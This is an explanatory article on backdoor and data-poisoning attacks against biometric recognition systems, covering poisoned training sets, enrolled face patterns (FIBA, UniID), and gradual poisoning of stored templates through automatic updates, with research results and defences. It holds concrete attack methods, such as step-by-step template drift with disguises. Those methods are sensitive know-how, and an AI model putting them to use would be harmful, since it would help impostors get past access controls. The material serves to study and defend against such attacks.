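# Data-Poisoning Backdoors in Biometric Recognition: Enrolment, Template Updates and Fine-Tuning

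## How biometric systems are trained, enrolled and updated, and what a backdoor is

A biometric system recognises people by a bodily or behavioural trait, such as the face, a fingerprint or the voice. It captures the trait when a person registers, keeps a record of it, and compares later samples with that record. People use such systems to unlock phones, pass border gates, approve payments and open office doors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in the system. The system works normally for almost everyone, but it wrongly accepts or rejects particular people, often only when a chosen pattern is present.

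An attacker can plant a backdoor through the data that a biometric system takes in throughout its life. Developers train its neural networks on large collections of samples, new people enrol, and many systems update their records as faces and voices change. Much of the research concerns faces. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, point out that face images are far easier to gather online than fingerprints or iris scans, which need special sensors. The abundance of face images helped face recognition advance quickly, but it also means that developers may train on images whose origin nobody has checked.

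### From the camera to the decision

Suppose an employee, Ana, stands in front of a door camera. In verification, she claims an identity, for instance with a badge, and the system compares her face with the record for that identity. In identification, the system searches all the records for a match. The steps before the comparison are the same in both cases. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors across whole face recognition pipelines, describes these steps.

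A detector, itself a neural network, locates the face in the picture and marks landmarks such as the eyes. An alignment step then turns and scales the face so that the eyes are always in the same place. Kilany and Mahfouz cite tests of FaceNet, a well-known face model, in which alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of the errors. Next, a separate network runs the liveness check, which many papers call antispoofing, and estimates whether the camera is facing a living person or a printed photo or screen. If the face passes, the feature extractor turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the sample. A good extractor places samples of one person close together and samples of different people far apart. Finally, a matcher compares the new embedding with Ana's template, the embedding or embeddings stored under her name, and accepts the sample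 if the two are similar enough.

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings often have 512 entries, but this example uses two. If Ana's template is (3, 4) and today's sample is (5, 0), the top is 3 × 5 + 4 × 0 = 15, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 15/25 = 0.60. A stranger whose sample is (−3, 4) gets (−9 + 16)/25 = 0.28. With a threshold of 0.35, the door opens only for Ana. At 0.65 it would open for neither of them, and at 0.25 it would open for both.

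Working systems use numbers of this size. *City Sentinel* (2026), which describes a camera surveillance system, gives a threshold of 0.35, chosen by experiment. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) compared frames from public videos of Brazilian politicians with the politicians' official portraits. Frames that scored 0.60 or more were mostly clear and frontal, while those at 0.30 or below were low-quality, heavily covered or in profile. The model picked the right person out of a gallery of 70,861 portraits for 99.97% of the high-scoring frames and 19.10% of the low-scoring ones. Part of that gap arises because the researchers used the same similarity score to form the groups. Still, one person's score can evidently vary widely with picture quality.

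Some systems apply the same logic to a distance instead of a similarity and accept when the distance falls below the threshold, as in the pipeline that *CipherFace* (2025) describes.

### Closed-set and open-set recognition

*LVFace* (2025) defines recognition as closed-set when all the test identities are also in the training set, and open-set when none of them are. A closed-set system chooses among the people it was trained on, while an open-set system compares embeddings of new people.

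A closed-set classifier has one output for each known person, so when a company hires someone, the operator has to collect photographs of the new employee, add an output and retrain the network. With an open-set system, the operator passes a picture of the new employee through the existing extractor and stores the embedding, without changing the network. In *City Sentinel*, each embedding takes up about 2 KB, and the software refreshes its list of enrolled people every five seconds.

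Developers nonetheless train open-set extractors on a closed-set task. The network learns to sort faces among the identities in the training set, and developers then use it to judge whether two pictures of people outside that set show the same person. *SphereFace Revived* (2021) describes this mismatch and a family of training methods that reduces it. These methods use cosine similarity both during and after training, and force a wide margin between the embeddings of different identities. Large-margin training of this kind is now standard for face extractors.

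The distinction matters to an attacker because a new employee's photograph enters the training data in a closed-set system, where it can change how the network treats everybody, but goes only into the template store in an open-set system. Le Roux and colleagues object that most earlier backdoor studies attacked closed-set classifiers, which do not represent modern biometrics. That seems right as a description of the field, though an organisation that retrains a classifier on staff photographs is still exposed to those attacks.

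"Closed-set" and "open-set" also have a second meaning. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (2017) calls a test closed-set when everyone who appears before the camera is already enrolled, and open-set when the system must also reject strangers. Diano and colleagues use the terms the same way. A modern door system is open-set in both senses. For poisoning, the overlap with the training data matters more, because it determines whether registering a person changes the network or only adds a record.

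### False matches and false non-matches

No threshold separates all pairs correctly, so evaluators count two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between a person and their own template that the system wrongly rejects.

In an invented test with 1,000 same-person comparisons and 10,000 different-person comparisons, a threshold of 0.35 rejects 20 same-person pairs and accepts 10 different-person pairs, so the FNMR is 2% and the FMR is 0.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.45 might reject 40 same-person pairs and accept one different-person pair, for an FNMR of 4% and an FMR of 0.01%. Lowering it to 0.25 might reject 10 and accept 100, which makes both rates 1%. The value at which the two rates meet is called the equal error rate. It allows systems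 to be compared by a single number, but few operators would use that threshold to control a door, since one stranger in a hundred would get in.

Many papers use false acceptance rate (FAR) to mean FMR and false rejection rate (FRR) to mean FNMR, though strictly the terms can differ slightly in meaning. In its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, counts errors per transaction, which may include several attempts. Its strictest certification level for login devices requires laboratory tests to show a false accept rate of no more than 1 in 10,000 and a false reject rate of no more than 5%.

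The chance of a false accept also rises with the number of stored records. For devices on which a user enrols several fingers, FIDO gives the overall false accept rate as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*B*, where *f* is the rate for one finger and *B* is the number of fingers enrolled. The same formula roughly applies to a search through many people's templates. If *f* is 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 people are enrolled, a stranger has about a 9.5% chance of matching somebody, assuming the comparisons are independent.

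All of these rates cover only people who make no effort to deceive the system. The FIDO document states that its false accept rate comes from impostors who present their own face or finger, and that the rate does not measure resistance to a dedicated attack. A system can therefore meet the 1 in 10,000 requirement and still contain a backdoor.

### Where new data enters

In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic divide the life of a biometric system into development, enrolment, recognition and template updating. New data can make lasting changes to the system at three points.

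| Entry point | What changes | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning set | The weights of a network, and so potentially the treatment of every user | The developer, data suppliers, hired trainers, and anyone whose published images the developer collects |
| Enrolment record | One person's stored template | The person who enrols, and the staff who run enrolment |
| Template update | An existing template | Anyone at the sensor whose sample the system accepts for the update |

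Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. It counts as training because it also changes the weights, the numerical settings a network learns.

Sources disagree on how realistic an attack on the training data is. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, consider it often unrealistic because developers restrict access, and they argue that enrolment is the easier target. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. Le Roux and colleagues add that developers commonly buy in both data and training. The risk depends largely on where developers get their data and models. According to Apple's *Facial matching security*, the company developed the networks for Face ID on more than a billion images, including infrared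 and depth images from studies with consenting participants. An outsider would struggle to slip samples into such studies, but a firm that downloads a public face collection, or a finished model from a stranger, has much less protection.

Enrolment is open by design because it has to accept people who are not yet in the system. Chen and colleagues give the example of a student who registers a disguised face at a university. A guard at the enrolment desk would help prevent this, but many organisations let people submit or replace their own pictures.

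Biometric systems can update a template without the user asking. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new face data for a limited number of further matches. If a face narrowly fails to match and the user enters the passcode at once, the phone takes another capture and adds it to the stored data, which it also discards in time. Lovisotto and colleagues call an update supervised when it needs extra proof of identity, such as a PIN, and unsupervised when a good match is enough. They also observe that current systems generally use the same threshold for accepting a person and for updating the template. Where that holds, a false match can both give the wrong person access and alter the template used for later comparisons.

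### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means inserting prepared samples into the data used to build a model or template. NIST uses "poisoning" only for attacks during training, but Lovisotto and colleagues also apply it to stored templates, and Chen and colleagues to the database of enrolled faces. The wider use makes sense for biometrics, because whether a person is accepted depends as much on the template as on the network.

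NIST uses the term availability poisoning for attacks that raise a model's error rate overall, and notes that ordinary performance figures usually reveal them. A backdoor leaves ordinary performance nearly unchanged. In the classic form, published in 2017 as BadNets, the attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The network learns its normal task, but also learns to assign images with the pattern to that class. The pattern is called a trigger, a term that covers any visual pattern, object or sound that activates a backdoor. In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels unchanged, so a person who checks them finds nothing wrong, but such attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

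An open-set extractor outputs embeddings instead of class labels, so the backdoor has to act on the embeddings. Le Roux and colleagues describe it as reserving a region of the embedding space. The extractor maps every face that carries the trigger to that region, regardless of whose face it is. Two different people with the same trigger then have similar embeddings, and the unmodified matcher accepts them as the same person.

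Some backdoors need no trigger. In the template attack that Lovisotto and colleagues study, the attacker gradually changes the victim's template until the system accepts the attacker's own face without a disguise.

The poison rate of such an attack is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered, so 50 altered images in a set of 10,000 give a poison rate of 0.5%. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. For an extractor, this can be the false match rate calculated only on pairs of different people who both carry the trigger. The same network can have a false match rate of 0.1% on ordinary pairs and close to 100% on triggered pairs.

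A success rate for the extractor alone can overstate how often an attack works, because a face has to get through the detector and the liveness check first. Le Roux and colleagues therefore multiply the pass rates of the stages to get what they call a survival rate. In one pipeline with a backdoored extractor, up to 97.8% of triggered pairs matched once they reached the extractor, but the survival rate was at most 71.3%. With small patches as triggers, only about 20% of the faces got past the liveness check. They also found that a backdoor in the detector or the liveness check could cause false matches even when the extractor was clean.

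### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

A presentation attack takes place at the sensor. The standard ISO definition, which FIDO adopts, covers any presentation meant to interfere with the system's operation. A common example is holding a photo to the camera. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, and images or videos of other people.

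An adversarial example is an input computed to make a model err when nobody has tampered with the model itself. Many contain digital changes too faint to see, but NIST also describes printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for another person. Kilany and Mahfouz call the first kind of attack obfuscation and the second impersonation. The attacker exploits weaknesses that the network acquired in normal training, and often has to compute a new pattern for each pair of attacker and victim.

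In a morphing attack, the attacker enrols a picture that blends the faces of two or more people. Its embedding lies near each person's own, so all of them can pass as the registered person. The attacker needs pictures of everyone in the group, and the method works less well as the group grows. Chen and colleagues cite a related technique that uses a disguised face at enrolment, and its success rate fell almost to zero with ten attackers.

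These attacks differ in what would stop them. Replacing the network with a clean copy removes a backdoor in the weights, and deleting a poisoned template removes one in the record. Neither step helps against a photo held to the camera or an adversarial example, because those attacks don't alter the system. Deleting the enrolment record does end a morphing attack, so morphing is the closest of these to template poisoning. However, a person who wears a trigger in front of a camera is also carrying out a presentation attack under a strict reading of the ISO definition, and researchers disagree on whether a pattern enrolled with a clean extractor counts as a backdoor.

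### Attacker, insider, victim and non-victim

An attacker is someone who plants or uses the backdoor, and different people may do each. An insider is an authorised user who helps, usually by enrolling a prepared sample. In Le Roux and colleagues' main scenario, the attacker poisons the training data, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and the attacker later wears the same trigger to pass as the insider. Because the insider agrees to be impersonated, the harm falls on the organisation that the system protects.

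A victim is a person whose identity the attacker takes over, or whose recognition the backdoor disrupts. Lovisotto and colleagues consider an attacker who has one picture of the victim and physical access to the sensor, but no help from an insider. Such an attacker has a reason to keep the victim's own error rates low, because a user whom the phone keeps rejecting may enrol again and erase the poisoned template.

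Everyone except the victim, the person the attacker has chosen, is a non-victim. Non-victims usually make up nearly all of the people in a test, so average accuracy barely reflects how the system performs on the victim, and accuracy needs to be reported separately for the two groups.

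## Enrolling a pattern that other people can wear

In October 2019 a British woman discovered that other people could unlock her Samsung Galaxy S10 with their fingerprints after she put a cheap gel cover over the screen. She had registered only her right thumb, but her other fingers and her husband's also opened the phone, according to TechCentral.ie's *Galaxy S10 bug lets strangers bypass your fingerprint scan, Samsung admits*. Segarra (2019), in *Samsung Galaxy S10s With Screen Protectors Can Be Unlocked by Anyone*, adds that the woman found the same fault when she tried a relative's phone.

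The British newspaper The Sun published the story first, and other outlets had picked it up by 17 October. Samsung explained the fault the next day. On 24 October, SamMobile's *Samsung to fix Galaxy Note 10 and S10 fingerprint flaw* (2019) reported that a software fix was already out in South Korea and that Samsung had promised a wider release within 24 hours.

The phones read fingerprints with an ultrasonic sensor under the glass, a type some companies had promoted as harder to fool than an optical one (Android Police, *Galaxy S10 in-display fingerprint sensor reportedly rendered insecure by cheap accessory*, 2019). Samsung said in its *Statement on Fingerprint Recognition Issue* (2019) that the sensors had recognised three-dimensional patterns on certain silicone covers as users' fingerprints. The fault affected the Galaxy S10, S10+, S10 5G, Note10 and Note10+. Samsung told owners who used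 such covers to remove them, delete every stored fingerprint and register again.

Installing the fix was not enough. Samsung's *Fingerprint recognition related to front screen cover* warns that a fingerprint registered before the update may contain wrong information. If a cover's texture had become part of the template, the updated software would still compare new samples with that flawed template. Samsung's *The same symptom still recurs after update* tells owners whose phones still unlock through a cover to delete the old prints. After the update, the phones may also refuse to register or scan a finger through a cover, especially one with bumps or dots.

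Enrolling through the cover could leave a bad record, because the phone would store the cover's texture and later find the same texture under everybody's finger. But nobody has shown that the fault required this, and one video suggests that it did not. The technology blog Pixel Envy describes the video, in which a user registers a fingerprint on a bare screen, then lays a clear case over the display and unlocks the phone with a different finger. Gizmodo Australia reproduces the user's post, which says in Korean that the filming starts with the registration. One video on social media is weak evidence, but it fits Samsung's advice, which covers owners who had "registered or scanned" a fingerprint with a cover on. Samsung did not say whether a scan alone could change the template.

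### A deliberate version for faces

In what Chen and colleagues call the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), an insider enrols while wearing a printed pattern on the face so that the system stores the pattern. Anyone who later wears the same pattern matches the insider's record. Nobody has to tamper with the network or its training data. Making the pattern also requires no photographs of the people who will wear it, so the insider could sell copies to strangers.

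The attack exploits the way face networks tell people apart. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs of different people and masked the same region in both pictures. Masking the eyes or nose made the two people's embeddings much more similar, while masking the mouth or cheeks had less effect. The networks evidently rely on a small part of the face and have trouble telling people apart without it.

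FIBA replaces those features instead of only hiding them. A computer adjusts the pattern until unrelated people wearing it get embeddings close to the insider's when the insider wears it too. An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose an embedding has three entries, the first two depending on the person's own features and the third on the pattern. With bare faces, Ana, the insider, has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and Ben, a stranger, has (0, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. When both wear the pattern, their embeddings become (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2). The dot product is now 4 and each length is √5, so the similarity is 4/5 = 0.80. The first two entries differ as much as before, but the third, which Ana and Ben share, now outweighs them.

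If Ana enrols with a bare face and only Ben wears the pattern, the system compares (1, 0, 0) with (0, 1, 2) and the similarity is still 0, because Ana's template does not contain the pattern. Real networks do not separate a person from a pattern this neatly, but the example shows why the attack needs an insider to enrol the pattern, and only once.

### Results on six face models

Chen and colleagues first tested FIBA on digital images. They made patterns for five insiders per dataset and tried each on 500 pictures of other people. They computed the patterns with one face model, then tested them on that model and five others. An attacker who does not know which model a system uses would need the patterns to work on models they were not computed with.

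Every attempt succeeded on the model used to compute the pattern. On the other five models, success depended heavily on which photographs were used to compute the pattern. Patterns computed from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity portraits, succeeded in 92% to almost 100% of attempts, while those computed from LFW, an older collection of web photographs, succeeded in 52% to 86%. The researchers attribute the difference to picture quality. Without the pattern, at most about 1.5% of comparisons matched in any of these tests.

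The researchers used a threshold of 0.35 for all six models, slightly stricter than the models' usual values of 0.22 to 0.33. Even a much stricter threshold would have helped little, because the success rate on most models stayed high until the threshold came close to 0.7. In the comparison of Brazilian politicians' portraits with video frames described earlier, a similarity of 0.60 indicated a clear, frontal picture. A threshold that stopped FIBA would therefore also reject many legitimate users when their pictures were less than ideal.

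Three face detectors, two of them commercial, still found between 80% and 100% of the faces disguised with the pattern.

### Five commercial services and three devices

Commercial face recognition services varied far more than the research models did. Chen and colleagues tested five services with 500 digital images each, at each vendor's own threshold, and counted an attempt as a failure if the service found no face. They then tested printed patterns on real people. Five volunteers played the insiders and five others the attackers, giving 25 attacker-insider pairs. In one version the researchers enrolled a digitally prepared image, and in the other a photograph of the insider wearing the print.

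| Service | Digital images | Digital enrolment, print worn at login | Print worn at enrolment and login |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| B | 100% | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| C | 99.6% | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| D | 42.7% | 6 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| E | 18.6% | 4 of 25 | 2 of 25 |

All five vendors claim an accuracy above 99% and a false positive rate below 0.1%, so a buyer cannot use those figures to tell service A from service E. The researchers suspect that the two more resistant services use more robust models or detect the patterns, but they could not inspect the services to check. A service where 19% of attacks succeed is still unsafe if an attacker can try repeatedly.

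The physical results come from small samples. Even if the 25 pairs were independent trials, 24 successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 80% to nearly 100%, and the pairs are not fully independent because the same ten people appear in all of them. Service C's drop from 99.6% to around 60% is large enough to suggest a real loss between the screen and the printed object, but the differences between the two enrolment methods are too small to interpret.

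Chen and colleagues also report that success against one service stayed above 95% as the light changed and above 85% at angles of up to 20 degrees to either side. These figures are limited evidence of success in real conditions, because the researchers put the printed pattern on photographs of volunteers and then changed the brightness and angle in software. A real lamp or a turned head also changes shadows, reflections and the shape of a flat print on a curved face.

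The last tests used three face recognition terminals with built-in liveness checks. Chen and colleagues enrolled five disguised insiders on each, and five other volunteers tried to pass as them. An attacker could adjust the pattern and try up to three times, and an attempt counted as a success only if the device identified the attacker as the insider whose pattern they wore. All 25 pairs succeeded on one device and 5 on another. For the remaining device, the paper reports "42.00(13/25)", but 13 of 25 is 52%. The text repeats the 42%, so it is unclear whether the percentage or the count is wrong. The error remains in the third version, posted in June 2024.

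When the attackers wore an ordinary face mask as well, all 25 pairs succeeded on all three devices. In the invented example, a mask that halved the entry for Ben's own face would change his embedding to (0, 0.5, 2) and raise his similarity to Ana's record from 0.80 to about 0.87. The vendors had advertised that their devices could recognise people in masks. Chen and colleagues recommend that devices ask users to take their masks off, and they reported their findings to the affected vendors.

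### The same kind of patch without a prepared record

To find out how much enrolling the pattern contributes, Chen and colleagues repeated the digital test with the insider enrolled without it. They computed a pattern meant to make any wearer match the insider's bare face. This is a conventional adversarial example, and the task is harder because the pattern has to imitate one person's features on many different faces.

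The conventional patch succeeded in 82% to 97% of attempts on the model used to compute it, but it transferred badly to the other models. Averaged over the five unfamiliar models and four datasets, it succeeded in about 35% of attempts, compared with about 98% for FIBA with the same source photographs. The patch's success rate ranged from 0.2% for one model tested on faces photographed years apart, where FIBA reached 97.78%, to 85% in the most favourable combination. Preparing the record made the attack more successful and much less dependent on knowing the target system.

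### UniID: a record that matches several bare faces

The attackers in FIBA have to wear something conspicuous every time they use the door. *UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which only the insider wears a patch, and only at enrolment. The patch shifts the stored embedding to a point between the insider and a chosen group of attackers, who can then pass with bare faces. In an early test, the insider's similarity to the record fell by only about 0.1, so the insider could still use the door normally.

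As in a morphing attack, the people who prepare the patch need photographs of every attacker, and one record has to lie close to all of their faces. Geometry alone sets a limit. Suppose *n* people have embeddings of length 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0. The best compromise is their average direction, and its similarity to each person is

1/√*n*

That is 0.71 for two people, 0.50 for four and 0.33 for nine. At a threshold of 0.35, a single record could match at most eight such people. In practice the maximum is lower, because a small patch on one person's face cannot move the embedding wherever the attacker wants.

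When attackers were picked at random, the patch rarely worked for more than one person. Wu and colleagues tried all 1,023 possible groups from a pool of ten and counted a success only if every member matched. The patch succeeded for nine of the ten single attackers, 22% of the pairs, 3% of the groups of three and no larger group. The researchers then chose groups whose faces were already similar to one another and to the insider's. Across six models and two datasets, with full access to the model, the average success rate was 99% for one attacker, 69% for three, 39% for five and 11% for ten.

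Chen and colleagues' finding that the attack almost always fails with ten attackers holds for only three of the six models. On one of the others, the attack's success rate was still 52% with faces from CelebA. Wu and colleagues think the two weakest models were worse at separating people because they had a simpler design and a smaller training set.

The attack's success rate fell faster in the physical world as the number of attackers grew. In tests with 20 volunteers and two commercial systems, it was 86% to 87% for one attacker, 41% to 47% for two, and 2% or less for three or more. Strong light also reduced the success rate, to nearly 10% at twice the usual indoor brightness.

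A stricter threshold works better against UniID than against FIBA, because most of UniID's similarity scores lie between 0.2 and 0.6. But it still rejects too many legitimate users, nearly 40% when Wu and colleagues raised it far enough to suppress the attack.

A guard at the door could notice a FIBA pattern but would have no reason to stop a UniID attacker, who wears nothing unusual. The UniID patch is visible only during enrolment. But UniID works for a small group of known people, while there is no comparable limit on how many people can use a FIBA pattern.

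### How often somebody watches

Both attacks assume that a person can enrol with something stuck to their face. To find out whether this is realistic, Wu and colleagues surveyed 52 people who had used face authentication. About 48% had been photographed on the spot, 23% had uploaded a picture, and 29% had done both. About 85% said nobody had supervised the enrolment. Chen and colleagues extended the survey and asked about supervision at login, which was also rare.

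These surveys suggest that unsupervised enrolment is plausibly common, but they don't show how common it is at the places an attacker would care about. The samples are small, and most of the people in Chen and colleagues' own survey were university students. The questions did not distinguish between a payment app and a laboratory entrance, where a guard might well be present. Wu and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither people nor machines check uploaded photographs, but they did not audit any operators.

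Supervision also helps only if the supervisor knows what to look for. Wu and colleagues point out that guards usually have no training in information security and might take a patch for something harmless. They also tried patch detectors designed for general image classification, but UniID still succeeded 79% of the time with one attacker. A later section covers controls designed for enrolment.

### Whether an enrolled pattern is a backdoor

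Chen and colleagues call FIBA a backdoor, while Le Roux and colleagues call it an "enrollment-stage adversarial example" and reserve the word backdoor for networks that an attacker has altered. Neither group disputes how the attack works, but the name affects where a defender looks for it.

FIBA could be called an adversarial example because it leaves the extractor untouched and exploits a weakness from normal training. Chen and colleagues concede that existing backdoor defences do not apply to it, since there is no altered model to detect. *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) also provides a precedent for this narrower label. It uses the term for a picture with faint added noise that an adversary registers and that matches several people.

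But a recognition system includes its enrolled records as well as its extractor. The pattern works only after the insider enrols, and then it works for anyone who wears it until somebody deletes the record. Other users notice no difference, and an accuracy test on their faces would look normal. An ordinary adversarial example makes no such change to the system. By the earlier definition, the system has a backdoor even though the extractor does not. UniID also meets that definition, but it needs no trigger at login because its record matches particular people. The Samsung fault does not meet it because nobody planted anything.

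The distinction affects how the operator should repair the system. As with any poisoned template, the operator has to delete the record, but the extractor will still have the weakness, so another insider can enrol the same kind of pattern. Defenders may miss this weakness if they think only of backdoors, or forget to clean the database if they think only of adversarial examples.

Le Roux and colleagues also tested FIBA in a complete face recognition pipeline. Once the disguised faces reached the extractor, 97.1% of the pairs matched. After losses at face detection and the liveness check, the survival rate was 23.6%. The rate was roughly 20% for comparable patches used with a deliberately poisoned extractor, though FIBA's pattern was larger and easier to see. A clean extractor was therefore about as useful as a poisoned one to an attacker with an insider's help.

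The 23.6% is not a good estimate of how much protection a liveness check provides, because the checker in that pipeline rejected 96% of ordinary live faces, so almost nobody could have used the system. It accepted about 25% of faces with the FIBA pattern, so wearing the pattern made a person more likely to pass. The same caution applies to the pipeline's other survival rates with a clean liveness checker.

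### An attempt to train the weakness away

If the extractor relies too heavily on a few features, the obvious remedy is to train it to use more of the face. Chen and colleagues tried this with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors so that it learns to handle them correctly. For each batch of faces, they computed one small change that made all the embeddings as similar as possible, then trained the network to tell the faces apart despite that change. They tested the network with a FIBA pattern they had prepared on a different model, measuring how similar the disguised faces were.

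At first the defence worked, and the similarity of the disguised faces fell. As training continued, it rose again, while accuracy on ordinary faces declined and eventually collapsed. The researchers suspect that the network's high accuracy depends on the same local features that FIBA exploits, so training it away from them also damages normal recognition. A network that can no longer tell people apart cannot resist the pattern, because it gives different people similar embeddings with or without a disguise.

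The experiment covered only one network and one training method, so it does not show that every such defence must fail. Stopping early might preserve some of the initial benefit, and a method that starts from scratch might do better than one that alters a finished model. Chen and colleagues present the defence as preliminary and also advise operators to require a second form of authentication, such as a PIN, so that wearing the right pattern is not enough to get in.

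## Poisoning a stored template through automatic updates

FIBA and UniID need an insider who is allowed to enrol and willing to register a prepared face. Automatic template updates let an outsider alter someone else's template, because the system adds samples it accepts as that person. The attacker begins with a disguise that the system barely accepts as the victim. Once that sample is in the template, the system also accepts a slightly different face, and after enough repetitions it accepts the attacker with no disguise.

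Ageing, beards, glasses and lighting change how a face looks to a camera, so a stored template fits less well over time. In a procedure researchers call self-update, the system adds the samples it accepts to the template, on the assumption that they came from the enrolled person.

### A worked example on a line

In an invented example of the attack, each embedding is a single number. A victim enrols ten samples, all at 0, and the system accepts anything within a distance of 1 of the template. The attacker's own face is at 1.5. By changing their disguise, the attacker can produce a sample anywhere between 0 and 1.5, and they always submit the one closest to their own face that the system currently accepts. Each of these samples is called an injection.

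Suppose the system compares new samples with the average of everything in the template. The first injection, at 1, moves the average to 1/11, or 0.09. The second can then be at 1.09, which moves the average to 0.17. The next five move it to 0.25, 0.32, 0.39, 0.45 and 0.51. The steps get smaller because each new sample is averaged with more old ones. The system accepts the attacker's bare face once the average passes 0.5, which happens after seven injections.

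If the system keeps only the latest ten samples, each injection also removes one of the victim's samples. The average moves to 0.10, 0.21, 0.33, 0.46 and 0.61 over five injections, and the system then accepts the attacker.

Some systems compare a new sample with the nearest stored sample instead of with an average. A single injection at 1 is enough against these systems, because the attacker's face is only 0.5 away from it.

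An operator could require a closer match for an update than for access. If updates require a distance of at most 0.75 while access still allows 1, the attacker needs ten injections instead of seven with the full average, six instead of five with the ten-sample window, and still only one with nearest-sample matching.

### How Face ID updates its template

According to Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025), Face ID can temporarily add to its template after a successful match, or after a near miss if the user then enters the passcode. After a match, the phone keeps the new embedding only if its quality is good enough. After a near miss, the phone discards the addition early if the user stops matching against it. Resetting Face ID deletes the template and any additions.

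Entering the passcode lets the phone learn from a face it has just rejected, such as that of an owner who has shaved off a beard, but it proves only that somebody knows the passcode. In November 2017, two brothers posted videos in which both of them unlocked the same iPhone X. According to MacRumors' *Face ID Appears to Fail at Telling Apart Brothers Who Aren't Twins* (2017), the phone at first rejected the second brother, but began to accept him after several failed attempts followed by the passcode. Another user told Cult of Mac that a phone set up for his brother's face gradually came to recognise his own as he entered the passcode by hand over a few hours.

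Both brothers had the passcode, so neither broke in. The cases are also anecdotes from the product's first months, but they show that a consumer template can drift towards a second person without special equipment, at least when the two people look alike.

They don't show that a stranger without the passcode could do it. Apple does not publish its thresholds, and its description does not specify whether a temporarily stored embedding can justify storing another one. If every addition had to match the original enrolment, an attacker could not use one injected embedding to get the next one accepted. The expiry rule would also force an attacker to keep renewing the poisoned data.

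### The first attacks on averaged faces

In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) simulated template poisoning against a simple face verification system. The system used principal component analysis (PCA), a method older than deep networks that describes each face as a mixture of a limited number of standard light-and-dark patterns. Each person's template was the average of ten images. The researchers photographed 40 people 60 times each with a webcam and paired each person as attacker with every other person as victim, which gave 1,560 attacker-victim pairs.

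They assumed the attacker knew everything about the system, including the victim's template and both thresholds. The quickest attack then follows a straight line from the victim's average face to the attacker's, with each sample as far along the line as the update rule allows. A real attacker would print these intermediate faces on paper and hold them up to the camera.

The researchers also adapted two lower bounds from earlier work on anomaly detection. Let *n* be the number of enrolled samples, *D* the distance between the two people's templates, and *r* the largest distance at which the system accepts an update. To replace the victim's template completely with the attacker's, the attacker needs at least

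*n* × (e^(*D*/*r*) − 1) samples if the system averages everything it has ever accepted, and

*n* × *D*/*r* samples if each update counts as one of a fixed number *n*.

(The paper prints the similarity threshold where the distance *r* should be.) In the line example, the bounds are 35 and 15. The first bound grows exponentially with the distance between the two faces, while the second grows only in proportion to it, so a system that adapts faster is also easier to poison. Both bounds are far above the seven and five injections the attacker needed to gain access, because the attacker can get access without completely replacing the template.

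The experiment followed the same pattern. With the fixed-size rule, most attacks replaced the template after 10 to 20 injections. After five, the system already accepted the attacker 10% to 20% of the time, up from about 1%, and after ten the rate was close to 50% for most victims. The victims' own acceptance rate hardly changed after five injections but fell sharply after ten, by which point the system accepted the attacker more often than the victim. When the system averaged all the samples, the attack took much longer, though the attacker's chance of being accepted still rose noticeably within a few injections. Halving the number of enrolled images to five halved the number of injections needed.

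A strict update threshold did not prevent this. Biggio and colleagues set it so that no impostor in their validation data could trigger an update, and for most users no genuine update happened either. The system gained almost nothing from adapting, yet an attacker could still poison it by placing samples deliberately. It also recognised users poorly before any attack, rejecting several of them more than half the time.

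*Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (Biggio, Didaci and colleagues, 2013) extended the attack to systems with several templates per person, to other matching methods and to attackers with less knowledge. *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes one such attacker, who had only a similar picture of the victim, such as one posted on a social network. The system averaged the latest five images. The attack needed more samples than one with full knowledge, but both gave the attacker a high chance of access about halfway through. The system also soon began to reject the victim, a side effect that Roli and colleagues say several templates per person can reduce.

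### Three deep networks and 1,000 pairs

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2020) objected to the assumption that an attacker can present any image they choose. Someone who can get a printed face past the liveness check could hold up a photo of the victim every time and would not need to poison the template. The attacker in their paper has one picture of the victim, does not know the template, and can change only what the camera captures.

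The attacker wears glasses with coloured frames. A computer adjusts the colours so that the network places the attacker's face partway towards the victim's. The first pair has to shift the embedding far enough for the system to accept the attacker as the victim. As the template moves towards the attacker's face, the attacker can use pairs that change the face less, until no glasses are needed.

Rejected attempts look suspicious and may block the sensor. Face ID, for example, asks for the passcode after five failures. To avoid rejections, the attacker practises on other people's faces to learn how strong a disguise usually has to be. When the attacker used this estimate, the system accepted about 80% of the samples presented.

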